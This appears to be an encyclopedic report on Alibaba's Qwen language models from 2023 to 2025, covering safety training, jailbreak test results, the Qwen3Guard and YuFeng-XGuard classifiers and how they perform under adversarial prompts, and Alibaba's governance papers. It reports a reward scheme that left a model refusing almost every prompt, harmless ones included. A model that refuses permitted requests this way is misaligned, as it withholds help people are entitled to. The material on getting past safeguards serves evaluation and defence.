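# Alibaba's Qwen models and its positions on AI safety and governance, 2023 to 2025

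## The Qwen releases and what their technical reports say about safety

Alibaba is a Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company based in Hangzhou. Its Qwen team develops a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. The family's full Chinese name is Tongyi Qianwen (通义千问). According to *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), "Qwen" comes from Qianwen, which means "thousands of prompts".

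Since 2023 Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and retrain it. The Qwen team often calls these open-weight models open-source, but it keeps the training data and some of its tools private. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block accounts and correct faults in the copies it runs. Alibaba has no such control over a model that somebody else has downloaded, so the model's safety depends on its training and on any safeguards the new operator adds.

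A model is first pre-trained to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and refuse some requests. Post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Alibaba publishes base models alongside the post-trained versions. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the base models as "unaligned to human preferences". A user who wants a Qwen model without refusal training can therefore start from the base model instead of removing that training from a post-trained one.

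### The Chinese rules for public models

In 2023 the Chinese government issued interim measures on generative AI services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法). Under Chinese rules, developers must register certain services with the authorities before offering them to the public, a process called model filing (备案).

In a 2024 joint draft paper, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）* ("Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach"), Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance and Alibaba describe the filing as the main way the industry puts the relevant standards into practice. These standards include the basic security requirements for generative AI services (生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求). The framework covers the safety of the training text, the model and the service. It reflects Chinese law and ethics and includes numerical thresholds.

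A footnote in the paper gives an example of these thresholds, with at least 4,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 95%. It cites no clause of the standard and does not name the test, so the figures indicate the scale of the exercise and not the legal wording. Chinese developers had completed 117 filings by April 2024.

These rules have limited reach over open-weight models. A filing covers a service offered to the public in China, and a company abroad that runs a downloaded Qwen model on its own servers offers no such service. Its copy of the model still contains whatever Alibaba trained into it to meet the Chinese requirements.

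### Releases, licences and use

Between September 2023 and May 2025, the Qwen team increased the number of downloadable sizes of its general model from two to eight, and its training data from 3 trillion tokens to 36 trillion.

| Release | Date | Open sizes (B = billion parameters) | Training tokens | Licence | Main novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | September 2023 | 7B, 14B | 2.4 and 3.0 trillion | – | First general series, with chat, coding and mathematics versions |
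| Qwen1.5 | First half of 2024 | 0.5B to 110B | 3 trillion | – | Wider range of sizes, including a mixture-of-experts model |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 72B, 57B-A14B | 7 trillion for most sizes | – | About 30 languages, long inputs |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 18 trillion | Apache 2.0, except 3B (Qwen Research) and 72B (Qwen) | More data, reinforcement learning in two stages |
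| QwQ | 2024, with a 32B version in 2025 | 32B | Built on Qwen2.5 | – | Dedicated reasoning model |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 (report) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | 36 trillion | Apache 2.0 | Reasoning and quick answers in one model, 119 languages |

Most of these models are dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Those with an "A" in their names are mixture-of-experts models. Yang and colleagues explain that each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts. A gating network G takes the token x and assigns each expert a probability, p = softmax(G(x)). Only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs E_i(x), each weighted by its p_i. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. This makes a large model cheaper to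 run, both for Alibaba and for anyone who downloads it.

For Qwen2, the team relaxed its quality threshold and obtained a data set of 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on it was not significantly better than one trained on 7 trillion. The team therefore trained the larger Qwen2 models on the smaller, cleaner set.

The licences became simpler over time. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, for five of the seven model sizes. The 3B model has a research licence, and the 72B model, the most capable of the open models, has Alibaba's own licence. With Qwen3, the company put the whole series, including the flagship, under Apache 2.0.

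Alibaba also kept some models closed. Tsinghua and Alibaba describe Tongyi 2.5, released in May 2024, as a closed version, unlike the open Qwen2 released the following month. Qwen-Max was also proprietary, and the team offered Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus only through Alibaba's cloud service. At least in late 2024, Alibaba was giving away models close in ability to those it sold. On Arena-Hard, which measures how much a judge likes a model's answers to difficult requests, Qwen2.5-Plus scored 81.4 and the open Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 81.2. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the open model led by 55.5 to 51.4.

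When it launched Qwen2.5 on 19 September 2024, Alibaba (2024) reported over 40 million downloads of Qwen models since April 2023 and over 50,000 models that other developers had built on them. These are the company's own totals, and the download figure does not measure how many people use Qwen, since one developer may download a model many times and one copy may serve thousands of people. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) gives 2025 figures of 16 million users and over 70,000 models for ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing models. Those figures include other developers' models, so they cannot be used to update the Qwen totals. In the same article, Ye Jieping, an Alibaba Cloud vice-president, describes the Qwen family as open across all sizes and types of media, which does not rule out the company keeping particular models closed.

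### Safety in the reports of 2023 and 2024

When Bai and colleagues discussed safety in 2023, they wrote mostly about data. They scored web text with several models, some of which identify offensive or inappropriate content, and checked samples by hand. They don't report the threshold they used or what share of the text they removed. For fine-tuning, they annotated conversations on violence, bias and pornography.

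The Qwen team's reinforcement learning used a reward model, a separate model trained on human rankings to score answers. The team tested it on seven data sets, which cover helpfulness, summaries and similar preferences but not harmlessness. In the human comparison of chat models, three annotators ranked the answers to each of 300 Chinese instructions by helpfulness, informativeness and validity. Neither test measures how often the chat model refuses dangerous requests.

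The Qwen2 report gives more detail about safety. Yang and colleagues list it among the subjects of their 500,000 fine-tuning examples and explain one way they produced the data. They compiled a set of principles on what answers should do and avoid, an approach that the AI company Anthropic had introduced as Constitutional AI. They then told a language model to write some answers that follow the principles and others that break them. This can give a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request, and direct preference optimisation trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In a later round, a reward model picked the best and worst of several new answers to form further pairs.

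The Qwen team also published a safety test. It collected "jailbreaks", prompts that tend to get past a model's refusals, and gave them to the models in different languages. The prompts covered illegal behaviour, fraud, pornography and privacy. The score is the percentage of harmful responses, so lower is better. The comparison models were OpenAI's closed GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

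| Topic | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 22.91% | 23.63% | 33.82% |
| Privacy | 2.47% | 3.37% | 15.03% |
| Fraud | 2.41% | 3.40% | 8.49% |
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.87% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that their model does better than GPT-4 and far better than Mixtral. They add that it still has much room for improvement, especially on pornography, a category they consider difficult even for humans.

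The lead over Mixtral is convincing. On privacy it is more than twelve percentage points, and a few dozen prompts would be enough to establish a gap that large. The lead over GPT-4 is less certain because the report does not give the number of prompts, so it is safer to say that the Qwen model is about as good as GPT-4. If the two models' answers are treated as independent samples, separating 2.41% from 3.40% on fraud with the usual 95% confidence would take roughly 2,200 prompts, and establishing the difference on pornography would take about 26,000.

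Yang and colleagues also do not list the languages or break the results down by language, so the average could hide a weakness in one of them. They do not explain who or what judged an answer harmful. They count harmful answers but not needless refusals, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero. They tested only the 72B model, although they recommend the 0.5B and 1.5B versions for phones and smart glasses. The same report is more detailed about possible leakage of test questions into the training data, giving percentages for nine benchmarks and two model sizes.

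The four topics concern everyday misuse. Nothing in the test addresses frontier risks, i.e. help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

### Harmlessness as one criterion among six

The Qwen2.5 Technical Report lists six criteria that people and automated systems used to label answers for the reward model: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and debiasing. Harmlessness requires the model to avoid content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour. Debiasing requires it to treat all topics equally, including gender, race, nationality and politics.

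The reward model combines these judgements into a single score, but the team gives no weights for the six criteria. It is therefore unknown whether a very useful but somewhat risky answer would score higher than a safe but useless one, and much of a model's behaviour on borderline requests depends on that trade-off.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then uses this score to train the model. The model writes eight answers to each query, and the reward model scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average of the eight scores, divided by their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The team trains first on the queries whose scores vary most. A harmful request that the model declines in much the same way all eight times presumably gets similar scores and therefore a low priority. If the model sometimes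 complies, the scores should vary more and the query should get a higher priority, provided that the reward model recognises the harmful answers.

Harmlessness is a smaller part of the rest of the post-training. The team lists nine areas of work in supervised fine-tuning, from long texts to logical reasoning, and safety is not among them. The list covers only improvements, though, so safety examples from Qwen2 may well have stayed in the training data. The offline stage of reinforcement learning used about 150,000 pairs of good and bad answers on mathematics, coding, instruction following and logic.

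The open benchmarks that the team chose for the post-trained models cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, instruction following and human preference. None is a counterpart to the Qwen2 safety test. The "alignment tasks" in the results measure whether the model follows instructions and whether people or other models like its answers, not whether it refuses to cause harm.

### How Qwen3 learned to reason, and where safety could enter

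A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, which improves results on mathematics, programming and other multi-step problems. QwQ was the Qwen team's dedicated reasoning model. Qwen3 has both a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length, and a non-thinking mode, in which it answers directly.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) first mentions safety in its description of the pre-training data. The team built a system that labelled over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. The labels help the team filter the text and choose the mixture. As in 2023, the report does not define unsafe text or give a figure for how much text the safety label excluded.

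Post-training of the largest models had four stages.

For Qwen3's cold-start stage, the team gathered problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of test cases. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to remove problems that were hard to verify or that it could solve without a chain of thought. QwQ-32B then generated several solutions to each remaining problem. The team discarded solutions with wrong results, heavy repetition, obvious guessing, contradictions between reasoning and summary, odd changes of language or style, or suspicious similarity to the validation questions. Qwen3 learned its first reasoning patterns from a small selection of the remaining solutions. All these filters concern quality, which is natural for mathematics problems.

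In the reasoning reinforcement learning stage, the model was trained with GRPO on 3,995 further problems whose answers a program can check. Over 170 training steps, the flagship's score on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. This kind of checker rewards correct answers but does not assess whether a line of reasoning would be dangerous in another context, so the stage adds ability and leaves how it is used to later training.

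The team combined Qwen3's reasoning and non-reasoning modes by fine-tuning the model on examples of both and teaching it to follow the flags /think and /no_think. The examples without reasoning cover coding, mathematics, instruction following, translation and other multilingual tasks, creative writing, question answering and role-playing. The list does not mention safety, although refusals would fit well here and the corresponding list for Qwen2 did include it. Combining the modes also lets a user cut the reasoning short at a chosen length and get an answer based on what the model has written so far, which the team did not train for.

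In the last stage, general reinforcement learning, the team rewarded the model on more than 20 kinds of task. Some rewards follow fixed rules, some come from a model that compares the answer with a reference, and the rest come from a reward model trained on human preferences. The tasks target instruction following, correct format, agreement with human preferences, tool use, and specialised scenarios such as answering from retrieved documents. Any safety training would most likely be in this stage, because the preference data could reward a refusal over a harmful answer. But the team describes the preference goal as helpfulness, engagement and style, and does not list harmlessness, which was an explicit criterion for Qwen2.5.

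The team trained six of the eight models, the five smaller dense ones and the 30B-A3B, on the outputs of larger models, a process called distillation. The small model first learns to imitate finished answers from its teacher. It then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Distillation needs about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process. With this method, a small Qwen3 model probably learns to refuse only where its teacher refuses and where the training prompts include such cases.

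The team evaluated the finished models on general knowledge, alignment (in the sense of following instructions and matching preferences), mathematics and reasoning, agents and coding, and multilingual tasks. None of these benchmarks tests safety or frontier risks. The flagship's rating of 2,056 on Codeforces, a programming competition site, is some evidence of the skill that a cyberattack would draw on, but it doesn't measure whether the model would assist with one. The benchmarks also don't test whether refusals hold equally well in both modes, or when a user cuts the reasoning short. Alibaba addressed part of the problem outside the model, with separate classifiers such as Qwen3Guard.

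Alibaba's own reports are the only possible source for much of this, because nobody can tell from the weights which text the company filtered out or what its labellers preferred. Results are easier to check, since anyone can download Qwen2-72B-Instruct and test it with jailbreak prompts, although repeating Yang and colleagues' exact test would require their prompts. The filing rules call for tests of models behind public services, so Alibaba probably holds safety results that it has not put into its technical reports. The list of Qwen3 benchmarks therefore shows only what the company chose to publish, which may be less than what it tested.

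The Qwen line has continued since. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a further model. *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026), which studies how reasoning models interpret words such as "some" and "or", includes both Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8.

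## How Alibaba's safety classifiers work and how they perform

A guard model labels another model's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, so that an application can block them. Anyone who downloads a Qwen model can run a guard alongside it, regardless of what that model has learned to refuse. The Qwen team introduced its own guards in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025). It built them on the Qwen3 models in three sizes (0.6B, 4B and 8B), released them under the Apache 2.0 license, and says they cover 119 languages and dialects.

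Qwen3Guard has two versions. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete prompt or answer and writes out a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream checks an answer token by token while another model is still writing it.

### Labels and training data

Qwen3Guard-Gen receives the safety policy, the conversation and a required output format. It gives the severity on the first line and any harm categories on the second. When it classifies a model's answer, it adds a third line showing whether that model refused.

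The nine categories are violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation, and jailbreaks, which applies only to prompts. The violence category includes weapons, and non-violent crime includes hacking. No category is specifically for frontier risks.

The three severity labels are unsafe, for content that is harmful in most situations; safe, for content that is harmless in most situations; and controversial, for content on which applications may reasonably differ.

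The team trained Qwen3Guard-Gen on 1.19 million samples, about 27% of them Chinese and 22% English. It wrote seed prompts for each category and used language models to generate more. Some prompts came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to flag prompts just for containing the word "make". Post-trained models rarely write unsafe answers, so the team took those from base models such as Qwen2.5-72B. It then combined labels from several Qwen models by voting. The team also translated material into 15 more languages. For most of the 119 languages, the guard therefore depends on what Qwen3 had already learned. The team's widest test covers about 40 languages.

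Few samples were clearly controversial, so the team created that label from disagreement:

1. It split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. On half A it trained two classifiers, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. This gave them different thresholds for calling something unsafe.
3. Both classifiers labelled half B. The team marked an item as controversial if they disagreed.
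4. It repeated the process with the halves swapped.

The report contradicts itself on which classifier is stricter. The team first writes that doubling the safe examples makes a model more permissive, but then describes the classifier trained with extra safe examples as the strict one, which tends to predict "unsafe". The second statement probably has the names reversed, since a classifier that sees more safe examples usually learns to expect them. This hardly affects the method, because the two classifiers disagree on the same items regardless of which one is called strict.

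Finally, the team used Qwen3-32B as a teacher to correct noisy labels, which raised the 4B guard's average scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

### Strict and loose modes

Most tests of guard models report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged items that are unsafe according to the test's own labels. Recall (R) is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), usually multiplied by 100. If a test contains 100 unsafe prompts and a guard flags 120 prompts, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is 81.8.

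Operators treat controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The choice makes a large difference to the 8B guard's F1 on English prompts. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a multilingual guard from another group, had the best average among the older guards.

| Test set | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
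| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average with one mode throughout | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

The people who labelled ToxicChat were more permissive than those who labelled Aegis, so no single threshold suits both. The controversial label lets an operator move the threshold without retraining the guard. The team also trained a 4B guard without this label. It scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis, in each case between the strict and loose scores of the three-label version.

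Having two modes also inflates the headline results. The Qwen team gives the 8B guard an average of 90.0 on these prompts, and notes that this uses the better mode for each test set. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's. An operator can reasonably choose the mode that suits its policy, but the team chose by test score, and the other guards had only one setting. The lead is firmer on English answers, where the 8B guard averages 83.6 using strict mode throughout, compared with 79.9 for the best older guard, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI.

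### Checking an answer while a model writes it

Chat applications usually display an answer as the model generates it, so users may see harmful text before a classifier can check the finished answer. An operator could run Qwen3Guard-Gen repeatedly during generation, but each run would have to process all the text so far again. Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the answer.

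For each token, the underlying Qwen3 model computes a hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Two small classifiers, called heads, use h to classify the text, one for the user's prompt at its final token and the other for the answer at every token. Each head computes a vector x = LayerNorm(Wh), where W is a matrix of learned weights. From x, it calculates one set of probabilities for the three severity labels and another for the harm categories.

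Training the answer head requires a label for every token, while the existing data had only one label for each answer. The team found the point where an answer turns harmful as follows:

1. It cut an unsafe or controversial answer off after a given token and had several language models continue it.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen judged the completed versions. The token became a candidate if at least 85% of them were unsafe or controversial.
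3. Qwen3-235B-A22B judged the cut-off text alone, without guessing how it would continue. This guards against blaming a harmless opening for what the other models added.
4. The first token that failed both checks became the boundary. That token and all later ones received the label of the whole answer.

The guard flags an answer only when it rates two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, so a single stray rating does not trigger a flag.

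The team tested the timing on 813 plain answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. The guard first flagged the correct sentence in about 86% of them. On 569 samples that included a reasoning trace, it caught the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the team acknowledges that the informal style of reasoning traces makes detection much harder. Streaming otherwise reduces accuracy only slightly. The 8B version averages 81.1 on English answers, compared with 83.9 for Qwen3Guard-Gen. Both averages use the better mode for each test set.

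The team also connected the 4B streaming guard to a system that deletes a flagged passage and makes the model try again. With this system, Qwen3-4B's share of safe answers to adversarial prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7% in non-thinking mode and from 43.8% to 72.0% in thinking mode, as judged by a larger Qwen3 model. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens in non-thinking mode and 101 in thinking mode.

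### Training Qwen3-4B with the guard's verdicts

Those starting figures are useful because the Qwen3 report has no safety benchmark. In them, the ordinary Qwen3-4B gave an unsafe answer to more than half of the adversarial prompts. In a second experiment, the team used Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B to retrain the model with reinforcement learning.

Qwen3-4B generated eight answers to each harmful training prompt. The team discarded prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the model can't learn from them. The team then compared two rewards. The guard-only reward is 1 if the guard classifies both the reasoning and the final answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. A model can earn this reward by refusing everything.

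The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score W from a separate reward model, WorldPM:

- If the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, the reward is min(−10, W).
- If the answer is a refusal, the reward is min(−5, W).
- Otherwise the reward is W.

Suppose WorldPM gives a safe and helpful answer a score of 3, a polite refusal 1, and a detailed but unsafe answer 6. The rewards are then 3, −5 and −10. The model is rewarded most for finding a safe way to help, and a refusal is still better than an unsafe answer. The formula penalizes refusals even when a request has no safe version and refusing is the right response.

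The test set contained 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. The team used WildGuard and Qwen3-235B as judges to avoid grading the model with the guard used to train it.

| Mode and training | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Arena-Hard v2 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, original | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5 | 42.0 |
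| Non-thinking, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, original | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7 | 55.9 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6 | 51.2 |

The guard-only model became safe by refusing almost every prompt. Many of those refusals were appropriate, since about nine in ten test prompts were harmful. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model must also have refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless prompts.

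The hybrid model is far more useful, though its measured safety depends on which model judges it. In non-thinking mode, WildGuard classified 1.9% of its answers as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. WildGuard is a small classifier like the guard that supplied the reward, so it may miss some of the same unsafe answers. Even by Qwen3-235B's count, the share of safe answers rose substantially, from 47.5% to 86.5%.

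The hybrid model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, gave answers that were preferred more often on Arena-Hard, but its thinking-mode score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9 to 51.2. This is a noticeable loss because thinking mode is meant for such questions. The team nonetheless concludes that the model keeps its general ability.

### Politically sensitive topics

The written definition of Qwen3Guard's political category is narrow. It covers the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or cause social harm. It excludes true criticism and ordinary opinion. But the model's instructions list the category only by name, so its training examples largely determine what it flags. The team does not say why it included the category, but China's content rules for public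 AI services are a plausible reason.

The team measured this ability on PolST, an in-house Chinese test set of 1,412 prompts (862 labelled harmful) and 4,038 answers. In strict mode, the 8B guard scored 88.6 on prompts. PolyGuard was the best of the others at 48.3, and the rest scored below 20. On answers, the 8B guard scored 90.4 and PolyGuard 46.5.

A guard that flagged every PolST prompt would score 75.8, so the other guards' low scores mean they let most of this material through. They had not learned Alibaba's policy, and the gap probably reflects what the developers consider harmful more than a difference in skill. The gap also inflates the results of Alibaba's guard in Chinese. Its average lead over PolyGuard on Chinese prompts falls from 16.7 points to 4.9 when PolST is excluded, even when the better mode is chosen for each test set.

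An experiment in Taiwan suggests that Qwen3Guard applies the category more broadly than its definition. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested several guards on 665 prompts drawn largely from Taiwanese chat and forum data. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard-8B wrongly flagged 21 of the safe prompts (3.9%), about three times its rate in loose mode. Eighteen of the 21 concerned politics. One asked the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, a request that involves no false information.

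Chu and colleagues work for a Taiwanese telecoms company and were promoting a competing guard. Their labels reflect what people in Taiwan consider normal debate, and strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe. Even so, an operator outside mainland China has reason to check this category before using strict mode. The Qwen team also warns that the guard may miss regional and cultural differences.

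### AAIG's guard and its alternative to refusal

In January 2026 AAIG, Alibaba's research centre for AI governance, released its own safety classifier. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes an 8B model, also built on Qwen3, and a 0.6B model distilled from it. AAIG trained the 8B model on 2.8 million samples. The classifier uses 28 risk categories from S-Eval, an existing safety benchmark. None is called "politically sensitive", although some cover extremism and illegal assemblies.

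The first token that YuFeng-XGuard writes names a risk category, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. Operators can set a separate threshold for each category. The model can then explain the decision if someone needs to review it. Operators of the 8B version can add, widen or narrow categories in the instructions without retraining the model. Its F1 score was 91 on a test with new e-commerce rules, but 75 when the instructions changed the scope of existing categories, where about a third of its flags were wrong.

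AAIG also retested Qwen3Guard with one mode fixed. Across ten sets of prompts, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B averaged 77.7 in strict mode and 78.1 in loose mode, compared with 79.4 for PolyGuard and 82.8 for AAIG's own YuFeng-XGuard-8B. Much of YuFeng-XGuard's lead comes from one test of harmless requests that look dangerous, on which it scored 41.9 and strict Qwen3Guard scored 10.0. Without that test, YuFeng-XGuard averages 87.3, PolyGuard 87.1 and strict Qwen3Guard 85.2. These results support the earlier finding that Qwen3Guard is competitive on prompts but not clearly ahead.

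Other work from Alibaba tries to improve the answers themselves. *Oyster-I* (2025), by the company's security department with Tsinghua and other universities, notes that some people who ask risky questions are in distress and mean no harm. A flat refusal leaves them without help. Its "constructive safety alignment" trains a model to guide such users towards a safe outcome, an aim close to that of the hybrid reward. Earlier research on Chinese models had also gone beyond refusals. *CValues* (2023) introduced a Chinese benchmark for both safety and responsibility, along with 145,000 prompts paired with better and worse answers.

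### Tests by other groups

Outside tests generally place Qwen3Guard among the stronger guards, but its results vary a great deal with the material.

Young (2025) compared ten safety classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of prompts from public data sets correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts, the largest drop of any classifier tested. Young suggests that it may have been trained on the public prompts or learned their style too closely, but says the experiment can't establish the cause.

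The new prompts are also debatable test cases. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many operators would want their model to answer. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about eight points. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole fall, so a high score on public tests is weak evidence of how Qwen3Guard would handle an unfamiliar attack.

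When few prompts are harmful, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. Young found that Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 10 of every 1,000 prompts to a service were harmful, the guard would catch about 8 of them and flag about 87 harmless ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares 35 guards on a collection that includes deliberately difficult harmless items, reports a false-alarm rate of 26.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard-Gen, which also missed 15% to 16% of the harmful items.

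Outside tests also found that Qwen3Guard is weaker on reasoning traces. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on the prompts, reasoning and final answers of models that included Qwen3-8B. In some cases a model described harmful steps in its reasoning and then refused in its answer, so an operator that displays the reasoning has to check it too. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 was 88.4 on prompts, 83.6 on answers and 75.7 on reasoning. The Qwen team had measured 84.0 on its own set of reasoning samples.

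YuFeng-XGuard-8B did best on reasoning, with 84.3. It had an advantage because Wu and colleagues took their unsafe prompts from S-Eval, also a main source of AAIG's training data. Guard size mattered little on prompts, where the 0.6B Qwen3Guard scored 85.5, but more on reasoning, where it scored 71.8.

Few of these tests concern frontier risks. *PGuard* (2026) includes prompts about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its guards read the internal states of the model they protect. The best of them reached an F1 of 83.3 on these prompts, and one built on Qwen3-8B reached 74.7. Both 8B versions of Qwen3Guard scored below 74.7, even in strict mode.

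## What Alibaba's governance papers argue

Alibaba's classifiers apply a safety policy to individual prompts and answers. Several parts of the company have also published views on how AI developers should manage risk and how far governments should regulate them.

The technology ethics committee is the most senior of these. Alizila, Alibaba's own news site, reported its founding, which the Chinese news site Huanqiu dates to 2022 in *阿里发布AIGC白皮书 AI发展要“防火墙+天花板”双管齐下* (2023). Cheng Li, then the company's chief technology officer, headed the committee. Its members included seven outside experts in technology, law and philosophy, as well as staff from DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research division, and from the legal and compliance teams. By the end of March 2025, according to a later Huanqiu article, Tongyi Lab, DAMO Academy and several other units had set up their own ethics governance arrangements.

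AliResearch, the policy think tank, writes about regulation and industrial policy. In January 2024 it published an article on American AI governance by Gu Dengchen, who later co-wrote the draft paper with Tsinghua University. Alibaba Cloud works on technical safety reports, and AAIG publishes policy papers and classifiers such as YuFeng-XGuard.

Much of this work is joint, so not all of it counts as company policy. The ethics principles and the rules for using Qwen are Alibaba's own, but it agreed the text of its joint reports with CESI and CAICT, which are government-linked bodies. Alibaba was one of many contributors to other reports. SenseTime and CAICT's *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), on the trustworthiness of large models, lists Alibaba Group and Alibaba Cloud among its main contributors. Three Alibaba Cloud employees were in the large working group behind the World Internet Conference's 2023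 report on responsible generative AI.

The committee's six principles are people-centricity, inclusion and integrity, privacy protection, safety and reliability, trustworthiness and controllability, and open co-governance. They date from the committee's founding, and Alibaba's *Model Governance* web page still listed them in 2026. The earlier English version had "accountable" where the current one has "controllability", which may only be a change of translation.

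Cheng's examples at the time came largely from online shopping. An algorithm that ranks products by clicks and sales favours established sellers, so Alibaba created a special section for new products. The principles list values but include no test of whether a model meets them.

### The three yearly reports

Alibaba published the first of its yearly reports, *AI治理与可持续发展实践白皮书* ("White Paper on AI Governance and Sustainable Development Practice"), in 2022. It released the second, *生成式人工智能治理与实践白皮书* ("White Paper on Generative AI Governance and Practice"), with CESI on 27 December 2023. According to Huanqiu, the second paper reviews public worries about generative AI, compares how countries govern it and recommends practical controls.

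Tsinghua and Alibaba sum up the 2023 paper in two ideas: "agile" governance by many parties, and a framework that classifies risks across a model's whole life cycle. Under such governance, authorities revise their rules as they learn how a technology behaves, and companies, academics, civil society and the public help shape those rules. At the launch, Xue Hui, a member of the ethics committee, defended this kind of governance by arguing that there is more that people don't know about AI than they do, and that no single company, university or institution can govern it.

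Two months later, Juan Deng of Alibaba presented a life-cycle scheme of this kind in *Exploration & Practice on Generative AI Governance* (2024). It has four stages: model training, service launch, content generation and content dissemination. Deng's types of risk include:

- personal information in the training data or in conversations, including unauthorised use and transfers across borders;
- generated content that is illegal, false or unethical;
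- technical weaknesses such as backdoors, data theft, adversarial attacks, unfairness and decisions that nobody can explain.

Tsinghua and Alibaba use the same four stages to describe the industry's governance tools, and add intellectual property to the concerns.

Dividing the life cycle into stages helps a developer decide where to put each control. Personal information can enter a model through training data, where the developer can filter it out, or through users' prompts, which need protection while the service is running. A false image is created at the generation stage but does most of its damage when people share it, so a hidden watermark can help others identify it.

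Deng's four-stage scheme fits a company that runs its own service. When Alibaba publishes a model's weights, it controls the training stage, but another operator may be responsible for the other three. The scheme does not include the decision to publish weights.

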